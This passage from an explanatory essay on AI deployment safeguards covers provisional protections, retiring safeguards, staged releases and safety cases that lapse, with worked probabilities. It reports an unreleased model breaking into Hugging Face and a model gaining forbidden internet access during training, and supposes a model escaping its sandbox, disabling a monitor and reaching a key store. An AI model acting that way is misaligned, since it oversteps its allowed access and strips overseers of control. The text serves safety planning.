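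A developer can also put safeguards in place before it knows whether a model needs them. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief. With this approach, a developer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before protecting against it, which matters when tests can no longer give a clear answer. The drawback is slower or more restricted service from models that may turn out to be harmless.

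Safeguards can't accumulate forever, because they cost money and slow people down. A reasonable way to retire one, drawn from Anthropic's code review, is to run a replacement alongside it and drop the old safeguard only where the replacement performs as well. Teams can also remove a safeguard when the danger it addressed is gone, for example because the agent no longer has access to a database.

Some components both improve the product and protect people. The second agent in the worked example, which reviews code changes, catches ordinary bugs and might also catch a change that sends customers' card numbers to an attacker. If a new model made so few ordinary bugs that the reviewer no longer seemed worth its cost, the company would still need to test the reviewer on malicious changes before removing it.

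### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives a new model to a few people first, then to larger groups. Any problems then affect fewer people, and the developer can fix them before the next stage. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which gave it nine weeks to develop safeguards before it released a similar model to everyone.

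Small trials often miss rare problems. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, a trial of 500 sessions has a 39% chance of producing it at least once. A trial of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance, but someone still has to notice and report the fault.

The people in an early stage also need to use the same software as everyone else. Claude Code's staff did not spot the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, partly because an internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also promised gradual releases and longer waiting periods for any change that might make Claude less capable.

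Staged release is better at finding accidents than misuse, because the trusted partners who get a model first are the least likely to attack anyone with it. Nine weeks without incident among those partners would be little evidence of what criminals will do. Staged release also can't help when a model causes harm before any release, as when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

### Safety cases that lapse

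A safety case applies only to a particular context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A new model, tool or group of users changes that context, so the old safety case may no longer hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supported using safety cases for advanced models but left open when and how developers should update them after release.

Developers can list every assumption in a safety case and say in advance what happens if one fails. A case for a training run might assume that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors catch at least 95% of attempts to find one, and that staff respond to an alarm within 30 minutes. If any of these proves false, the developer loses permission to continue until it has made a new argument, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

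OpenAI's pause in September worked much like this, since it began when a model got internet access that its training environment was supposed to prevent. The company had not yet published its guidelines on safety cases, so the pause did not test them.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines come close to making a safety case lapse automatically. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI wants a plan for pausing all affected training runs as soon as a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A different staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, so there is little evidence yet of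 how well they work.

A strict rule could stop work often. Suppose a case depends on eight assumptions, and each has a 95% chance of still holding for the next model. If they fail independently, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The developer would have to stop after about one in three new models, and would be tempted to write vaguer assumptions that are harder to disprove.

Having more barriers than necessary would reduce the number of stops. Suppose a developer has three barriers and can show that any two are enough. If each barrier independently has a 95% chance of holding, all three hold 86% of the time, but at least two hold more than 99% of the time. The safety case could then remain valid while engineers repair one broken barrier.

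That calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is least likely to be true after a jump. A model that is much better at finding security flaws might use that skill to get out of its sandbox, switch off a monitor and reach a key store. A developer that counts barriers separately should also test whether one model can defeat several of them in a single attempt.
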